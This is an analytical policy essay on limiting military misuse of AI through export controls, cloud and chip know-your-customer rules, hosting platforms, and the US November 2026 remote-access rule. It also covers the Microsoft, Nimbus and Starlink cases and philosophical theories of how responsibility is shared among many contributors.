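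Giving defenders a model first is useful only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, the chance that a given defender succeeds is:

*chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. The baseline μ is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, so its estimate of that gap can stand in for τ. With Commey's baseline rates, a defender would have about a 50 percent chance of a head start if an equivalent open model arrived after four months, and about 63 percent if it arrived after seven. Those rates are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a few months' notice would leave many organisations unprotected.

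The main weakness of Commey's model is that it assumes adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, both could download it on the same day. If most substitutes come from public releases like that one, adversaries gain less from restriction than in Commey's baseline, and their remaining advantage comes from theft, resellers and faster deployment. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes such shared events and that nobody has measured the two rates. A developer could still use Commey's model to check its reasoning, by naming the people it expects to delay and listing their other ways of getting the capability.

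### Control after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. By then, the developer can only withhold its next version or stop giving support, so the controls must restrict something else that users need. New users normally need a place to download the model and computers to run it on.

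MacCarthy thinks an American ban could reach both, since people generally get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He accepts that some people would still find copies, but compares a banned model to other illegal goods that ordinary companies avoid. It is plausible that companies would avoid a banned model, but an armed group that is already breaking the law would worry less about the ban, and would need only one person to pass it a copy. American law also has little power over foreign sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

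Controls on computing can delay the use of the largest open models but do little about small ones. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few armed groups own that many, so most would have to rent them from a compute provider that could refuse. By contrast, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as many laptops have. Developers can also make small models from large ones, as DeepSeek did when it released six smaller versions alongside R1.

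### What Hugging Face and GitHub remove

Hosting platforms already remove some files, though mostly for reasons unrelated to weapons. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and lets developers "gate" a model by requiring users to share contact details, accept conditions or wait for approval. Gating gives a publisher a record of who was granted access, but an approved user can pass the files on. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a forum notorious for racism, but some people had already downloaded the model.

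GitHub has had to decide what to do with code that both attackers and defenders want. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, which criminals were attacking at the time. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. That June, GitHub changed its rules to explicitly allow research on exploits and malware, while still banning the use of its site to deliver unlawful attacks. It kept the right to restrict such material in rare cases of widespread abuse. Under a similar rule for AI models, a platform could host a model that can find software flaws and restrict it only once someone was misusing it on a large scale, when copies would already have spread widely.

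Platforms also respond to legal pressure, sometimes by removing more than the law requires. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. GitHub took down the program's code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury said Americans could still copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. If a government banned a model without saying clearly what the ban covered, a platform might also remove related research and tools.

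Hosting sites do not usually remove a project just because it has been put to military use. GitHub warns users not to store data covered by American arms-export rules on its public site, but it continued to host ArduPilot after the strikes on Russia's airfields. Its staff could hardly have told from the code whether a drone was meant for farming or for bombing.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The leading precedent began in the early 1990s, when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States*.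 The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule requiring people to get official permission before they speak.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suggest. The court withdrew the opinion later that year to rehear the case with more judges, the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, and a judge eventually dismissed the case. The panel had also expressly left open whether machine-readable object code deserves the same protection.

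Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights, like object code, mainly serve as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to communicate. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law could restrict weights because of what they do, and that courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but held that the order targeted what the program did.

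Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because of what they are made of and how developers make them. This argument seems less convincing for the weights themselves than for what people write with a model. A model's training data is full of human expression, but a developer who publishes the weights is not repeating any particular message in it.

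That may be why *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet treats a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Blocking a model also prevents the speech people would have used it to produce.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposed in October that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even if it is unclear whether weights are speech. American courts have long required such protections when officials license speech. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, the government must go to court to justify a refusal, and the court must review it promptly. The *Bernstein* panel struck down the encryption rules largely because they lacked these protections. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also would not have met these requirements,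 since it took effect at once and gave no details of the security concern, although it concerned hosted access.

Vagle's approach is sensible because it would let Congress act before the courts have settled the legal status of model weights. The usual alternative to a licence is to punish people after they publish if they have broken the law, but punishing the publisher would not retrieve a dangerous model. The government's burden of proof would be difficult to meet because officials would need to test a model quickly and show a judge what it can do, possibly without revealing the dangerous answers in open court. Even a fair procedure would be much easier for Meta than for a volunteer project with no lawyers, whose members might stop publishing or move the work abroad.

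## Cloud, data-centre and satellite providers

Groups without the chips to run the largest open-weight models have to rent computing power, so a compute provider can still turn away or cut off a user whom the model's developer cannot stop. However, the provider normally knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but not what they are doing with it.

### What a provider can see

| Information | Does the provider have it? | How a customer could hide it |
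|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details | Yes | Use a reseller, a front company or a stolen account |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, because it bills for them | Divide the work among several providers |
| Pattern of use | Yes, in outline | Run the chips irregularly, which wastes money |
| Data and programs | Usually not | Encryption, on top of contracts and privacy law |
| Purpose of the work | Only what the customer tells it | Lie |

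A cloud provider can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one without opening any files, because the two use chips differently. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks at a nearly constant rate, and the chips exchange huge amounts of data. Running a finished model takes fewer chips at a time, and the load rises and falls with demand. The provider cannot tell from the load what the model is for, because a program that finds tanks in aerial photographs may use the chips in the same way as one that finds diseased crops.

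Providers own the machines, so they could often read more of their customers' data than they do. Hospitals, banks and governments would not rent from a company that looked through their files, so contracts usually forbid it. Some chips also offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the machine's owner even while the chip is processing it. A provider sees much more when it also runs the model, because it then receives every request. Microsoft does this when it sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

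### Two proposals for using that information

Banks have to find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme for the United States has four parts:

1. The government and industry agree on a threshold of computing power and revise it as technology changes. It should cover developers of the most advanced models and leave ordinary customers alone.
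2. Providers check the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones.
3. The government hires people who can run the scheme, understand the reports and enforce the rules.
4. It persuades other countries to adopt similar rules, so that a rejected customer cannot simply rent abroad.

Egan and Heim argue that controlling access to cloud computing would be more precise than restricting chip sales. A government that allows a sale has little control over the chip afterwards, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

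*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six others, gives providers a larger part in regulation. They would secure their data centres against theft and keep records for policymakers, as a bank might. They would also verify what customers say about their work and enforce the rules against those who break them. Verification relies on a simple calculation that needs no access to a customer's files:

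*operations used = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of use*

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it will train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training should take about 116 days. If the chips are still running at full load after 300 days, the company has used about 10²⁶ operations. The provider could report the discrepancy, and the regulator could ask for an explanation or order the provider to stop the work. The provider would have to supply facts and carry out orders, but not decide which models are dangerous.

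In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule similar to the first scheme. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which the reporting requirement was based.

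### What the checks would miss

Both proposals mainly address the training of large models, and using one takes far less computing. A customer who ran Kimi K3 for a month on 64 chips, the minimum its developer recommends, would use about 7 × 10²² operations even if the chips were as fast as H100s and never idle, which is less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. A threshold low enough to include such customers would also include many universities and small businesses, and would produce more reports than officials could read. Some weapons need no provider, since a drone that recognises targets can run its software on a chip it carries.

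Know-your-customer checks could delay a group that wants to train its own powerful model, but they would rarely affect one that wants to use somebody else's. This is their most important limit as a way to control weapons.

Customers can also divide their work among providers. A large training run is hard to split between distant data centres because the chips must exchange so much data, although developers are getting better at it. It is easy to spread the running of a model across ten providers, since each can run a separate copy. A government could require all providers to report to one register and add up the totals, but the register would hold sensitive information about every large AI project in the country.

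The privacy objection is that usage records reveal when a company is preparing a new model and roughly how large it will be. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both rent out computing and develop AI, so some of their customers are also their competitors. *Governing Through the Cloud* answers that providers already hold most of the necessary records and need not look at content. This is a good answer to worries about snooping, but a provider that doesn't look at content would not know the purpose of the work.

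Finally, a customer can use a foreign provider. American companies own most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI can track, so American rules would cover a large part of the market. They would not cover a Chinese data centre that uses Huawei's chips, but they could cover a Malaysian one that uses Nvidia's if the United States attached conditions to the chips, as it did in November 2026.

### The American rule of November 2026

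Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. In August 2026 an American agency was studying how they did so, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Renting them this way was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had since 2009 treated rented computing power, like cloud software, as outside export controls (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

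The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule controls the chips according to how a data centre will use them, rather than declaring renting to be an export. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter has "knowledge" that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS considers applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt.

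"Knowledge" is broader in export law than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a start-up in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 chips and belongs to a holding company whose owner is in Shanghai. If the data centre decided not to ask about the owner, officials could still find that it knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. The rule therefore contains a know-your-customer duty, though a narrower one than Egan and Heim proposed, because it covers where the customer's owner is based and not what the customer might do.

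If a data centre starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if someone else imported the chips. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier services as contestable. The threat of restrictions is still strong, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers to competitors that can.

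The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's advertised speeds give these results:

| Nvidia chip | Speed × bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
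| Rubin, at its training speed | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so 758 of them would take about four years to train a model the size of Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But they could run at least eleven copies of Kimi K3 at once, at 64 chips each. The rule makes it much harder for a Chinese company to train a leading model on rented chips, but lets it rent enough to use one. The threshold is fairly low by recent standards. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule exempted small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year per recipient, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s.

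The rule adds together "linked" data centres to stop a provider from spreading one customer across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that linked sites are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the threshold. It could use the 7,000 chips to run models or small experiments, but they would be poorly suited to a single large training run. If the company connected the sites itself, they might count as linked.

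A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals may therefore need a licence for chips that Microsoft could bring into the country without one. American ownership may make a data centre easier for BIS to supervise, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage.

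Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean news report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. If these reports are right, private companies went further than the rule, which requires a licence for the shipments but does not ban them.

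On 30 November Nvidia also announced that cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of each chip. The service had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The requirement should help against smuggling, which may become more attractive as renting gets harder. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. But a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. If someone in Beijing uses a chip that is in Kuala Lumpur, as its owner declared, only the data centre's own checks would show that.

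The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule partly by the risk that advanced AI will help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons. But the rule applies according to where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese games company faces the same restriction as a missile designer. This is easier to enforce than a test of purpose, because a provider can check who owns a customer. However, it blocks much harmless work and misses a weapons programme that rents 50 chips.

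### Chip sales to China and the Remote Access Security Act

Ten months earlier, BIS had made it easier to sell some chips to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, concerns chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as the H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to export these chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets several conditions:

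- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders as a result.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must check its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.
- The exporter must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places, or with parent companies there.

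Both rules therefore require companies to find out who uses a chip remotely. In January, however, BIS assigned the daily checks to the buyer, which may be a Chinese data centre. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of an exporter's certification, but American officials would find it hard to inspect a computer room in Shenzhen and even harder to learn whether a listed user is sharing its access with the army. A Malaysian data centre that wants more Nvidia chips has stronger reasons to be honest and is easier to visit.

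The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want the same chips outside China. On paper, a company in Shanghai had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. This is odd if the aim is to keep computing power from the Chinese armed forces, which could more easily take over the one in Shanghai. The rule makes more sense as a trade policy that allows limited, conditional sales to China and discourages Chinese companies from expanding elsewhere.

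Neither rule covers a chip that stays in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department restrict the access itself, wherever the chip is, without relying on a shipment or a change of use.

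The bill had not become law by early December. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) thought that it or something similar would probably go forward, but warned that badly designed restrictions could damage American interests. The bill would give the department a power but leave officials to choose a threshold, and providers would still have to find out who their customers were.

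### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Providers have also had to decide what to do about military customers whose identity they knew. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes.

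Microsoft knew that the Israeli defence ministry was a customer and how much storage it was paying for. According to the Guardian, leaked files showed about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The volume alone would not reveal the contents, since a television archive might need as much storage. What Microsoft's managers knew about the contents is disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021 to discuss moving sensitive intelligence material to Azure, but Microsoft said Nadella had not known what the data would be.

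In May 2025, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the report, it hired outside lawyers to look again. They examined Microsoft's business records, including accounts, emails and internal messages, but not the customer's files, which Microsoft had promised to keep private.

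On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued to supply other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

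Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The case is evidence that usage records can confirm an accusation, but someone outside the company had to make it first. The withdrawal may have changed little for Unit 8200. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft cut off the unit's access, and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

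### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon may have agreed not to restrict services the way Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including the defence ministry. In October 2025 the same three publications reported, from leaked Israeli documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting a government customer's use of their services, even when that use breaks their ordinary terms. Officials reportedly wanted the clause because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would press the companies to withdraw.

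The documents also described a system for warning Israel if a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. The company would make a small payment to Israel, with the amount based on the foreign country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States (+1). Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

The Intercept reported in May 2025 that internal documents written before the Nimbus deal warned that Google would have very limited insight into what Israel did with the services and could not restrict it. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work and that customers must follow its policies. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google probably could not enforce those policies.

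Public knowledge of Nimbus comes from journalists and employees, and their disclosures do not appear to have led to any restriction on Israel's use of the services. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against the contract. A government can legitimately want assurance that its hospitals and tax offices will not lose computing services in a political dispute. But the reported clause also covers the army, and it removes the main advantage of renting over selling, which is that the supplier can stop providing the service.

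### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, can see more of how people use its Starlink satellite internet service than a cloud provider can of its customers' work. It knows roughly where each terminal is, which is often what matters in a war. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink to communicate and control drones since the Russian invasion of February 2022. Starlink is not AI, but remotely operated weapons are of little use without a connection.

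In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Starlink did not work there, and Musk learned of the attack when Ukrainian officials asked him to switch it on. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The drones lost their connection and failed to reach their targets. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off a working service, but corrected this after Musk said that coverage there had never been active.

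In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut existing coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, also in September 2022. Soldiers reportedly lost contact with drones and artillery units, and an attempt to surround Russian troops stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this decision was much graver than the one about Crimea, because a company executive withdrew a service that soldiers were already relying on, in the middle of a battle and without a government order.

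No competitor had a comparable network of satellites in low orbit at the time, so Starlink was hard to replace and a refusal by SpaceX had far more effect than Microsoft's withdrawal from Unit 8200. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit the use of Starlink to control Ukrainian drones. That June the Pentagon announced a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine, which gave an elected government more influence over the terms.

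Russian forces used Starlink too, with terminals they had captured or bought through other countries. SpaceX does not sell in Russia, but it could not tell from location alone which army was using a terminal near the front. In January 2026 Ukrainian officials told SpaceX that they had found terminals on Russian attack drones. SpaceX first restricted fast-moving terminals. Ukraine then had civilians and soldiers register their terminals for an approved list, and in early February SpaceX blocked all terminals in the country that were not on it. Ukrainian officials said that many Russian units lost their connections.

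This was in effect a know-your-customer check. It worked because the government that compiled the list knew who the legitimate users were, and the company enforced it. Like other such checks, it could be evaded by getting someone else to register. Within weeks, Ukrainian officials warned that Russians were pressing the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war to register terminals in their own names.

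## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

SpaceX could block the terminals on Russian drones because it alone ran the Starlink network. The parts of an AI weapon more often come from suppliers that have never met. After an attack, each can truthfully say that it made only one part and did not choose the target. Whether that is an adequate defense depends partly on what people mean by "responsible."

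### Four meanings of responsibility

SCOPE, the Malaysian machine shop that made centrifuge parts for Libya, was *causally* responsible for some of Libya's nuclear programme, because its work helped bring the programme about. *Blame* also requires fault. If the police were right that SCOPE did not know where the parts were going, most of the blame belongs to the middlemen who deceived it. A *role duty* comes with a job or position, so a licensing officer has to check who will use an export even when nobody has done anything wrong.

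The *duty to repair* harm is a further kind of responsibility. Blomfield (2023), writing about climate change, describes it as a special obligation to help remedy a problem. Only people with the right connection to the problem have this obligation, such as those who caused it or benefited from it. Someone can therefore owe help without deserving blame, as a careful driver may after hitting a child who ran into the road.

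A cloud company may deserve no blame for an attack last year and still have a duty to check its customers from now on, because blame concerns the past and a role duty mostly concerns what someone should do next. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and others, reports a similar distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility.

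Several contributors can each be fully to blame for the same harm, so blaming one does not reduce the blame due to the others. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot a mayor. If either bullet would have killed her, each assassin is fully responsible for her death. The paper adds that people nevertheless tend to blame one party less once they have identified another. The cost of repairing the harm, however, is a fixed amount, so if one supplier pays more of a victim's hospital bill, the others can pay less.

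### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he criticises two common responses. Punishing individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the outcome. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, regardless of how much each contributed.

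Thompson would still look for responsible individuals, using two tests. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody was responsible for all the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but particular people may have been responsible for skipping the usual precautions when drilling the well.

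The harm may still be far greater than what the individuals can fairly answer for. Thompson therefore proposes appointing independent overseers who know the organisation well. Their job is to find and correct weaknesses in how it works, so people will know whom to blame if they fail. This proposal suits a government department better than a set of unrelated suppliers. Nobody manages both a volunteer software project and a drone factory, so a government or an industry body would have to create the role.

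Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, set out the four levels at which she found the problem:

1. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product.
2. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, often using code from outside the company.
3. The finished software depends on other software, which may be unreliable.
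4. The fault may lie in the hardware, or in how the hardware and software work together.

If a drone flies into the wrong building, investigators may have to consider all four. Machine learning makes this harder because developers now reuse whole models as well as code. A company trains a model for general use, and someone else adapts it for a purpose the company never tested. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. Their view is more plausible for harms caused by a bank with good records than for those caused by a drone that destroys itself on impact.

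### The responsibility gap

In the "problem of many hands", people did make the relevant choices, but they may be hard to identify, or each may have done very little. In a "responsibility gap", investigators might know exactly who did what and still find nobody to blame for what the machine did.

Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for defects, while the operator answers for what happens when the machine works as the manual describes. The manual gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory undermines this arrangement. In his example, a Mars rover learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this and the program was sound, but the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias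 concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers are to blame if they were negligent, but not if they warned the buyer of its limits or could not have predicted its choice. The commanding officer did not control that choice. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to bear full blame. No one can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

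His argument concerns machines with something like aims of their own. He grants that the autonomous weapons of his time resembled long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk of a miss. Harpy, which compares radar signals with a stored library, seems to fit that comparison too. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that responsibility can be distributed through the military chain of command even for more independent weapons.

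The two problems can also occur together. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds a responsibility gap when users and developers lack complete control of an AI agent, and a many-hands problem when several agents interact to produce a result. For the spread of weapons, however, the many-hands problem is usually more important. An armed group that sends a drone to kill civilians intends the deaths. If it launches a drone whose behaviour it cannot predict, it can still be blamed for taking the risk. What its suppliers should have done is a separate question, which would arise even if the drone worked exactly as the group intended.

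### How developers see their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI about how far they felt responsible for the harm it might do. The participants, all but one of them men, lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, four university researchers, and seven contributors to six open-source projects.

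The participants generally accepted that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity makes programming easier but also gives people a reason to ignore what happens outside their own part.

Participants explained their responsibility differently depending on where they worked in the chain. One who made general tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to produce gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations expected the client who deployed the service to deal with bias. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad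 that program managers dealt with the users, but he also said his company would check its customers, which the makers of general tools felt less able to do.

Growth weakened these connections further. One participant knew all his current clients but doubted that he could keep track of 10,000. Some open-source contributors held that users' freedom was the purpose of the work, and one said that "the whole point is you can't control that". A researcher who did military work took an especially narrow view of responsibility. He worried about measurable bias in weapons but less about whom his customers would aim them at.

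Some interviewees did take responsibility. One company cancelled a contract after a customer's use of its software drew public criticism. A computer-vision engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would flag their breaks. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client left. She could act because she had seen the videos, which the developer of a general tool would never have received.

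Widder and Nafus found some participants through their own contacts and other participants, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are, though it is better evidence of how developers explain themselves. Developers' claims that they are powerless also call for some caution, because people have an interest in believing that a problem is someone else's responsibility.

Later work describes the same pattern between organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that poor records make failures hard to trace, which creates a "nobody's fault" environment. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity and the supply-chain metaphor among four common barriers to responsible practice. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability fails, including the spread of responsibility across a supply chain. Both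 it and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cite Widder and Nafus on that point, so some of the agreement comes from repeating one small study.

A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares AI developers to Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes because it had outsourced the work. The comparison shows that a company's view of its own responsibility can change. But Nike was a buyer and could put pressure on the factories by threatening to cancel its orders. Many AI developers are suppliers, and a volunteer who has published code has no similar leverage over the people who use it.

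### Five grounds, and an objection to each

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", while keeping the regulated user of an AI system as the main responsible party. Philosophers who write about the duty to repair often add benefit as a criterion.

*Contribution* is the part that a supplier's product, work or service played in the harm. There seems to be little reason to hold a company responsible for an attack to which it contributed nothing. However, contribution alone would make far too many people responsible. For example, a drone needs screws, but few people would blame the company that made them.

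*Knowledge* means what a supplier knew, or should have found out, about the likely use. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* notes that a person who did not know and could not have known that an act would do harm is plausibly not to blame. But suppliers can protect themselves by not asking how their products will be used. Thompson answers that deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse, and that an executive can be to blame without having foreseen the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable.

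His answer works less well for general tools. Anyone who publishes drone software today can foresee that somebody will attach explosives to a drone. If foreseeing this were enough for blame, every developer of such software would deserve it, but if blame required knowledge of a particular attack, almost none would. A sensible test lies between the two and depends on how likely and serious the misuse is. Information also gets lost between suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons: firms keep it confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when someone combines their products.

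*Control* is a supplier's power to withhold, limit or withdraw its contribution. A supplier can give up control by publishing a model's weights or by signing a contract that forbids it to suspend a customer. Van de Poel and Sand describe the common assumption that nobody can be responsible for things beyond their control. If losing control were always an excuse, a company could avoid responsibility by recklessly giving control up. It is fairer to judge the company by the control it had when it made that choice.

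*Capacity to prevent harm* is broader than control because it includes power over what others do. For example, a hosting platform can remove a model that someone else made. Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* adapts the philosopher David Miller's example of injured mountaineers, which shows why capacity matters. If a climber is badly hurt, the strongest member of the team should perhaps go down with him, in case he needs carrying. But capacity does not always come first, since a teammate who caused the injury might be the most appropriate one to help, as recompense.

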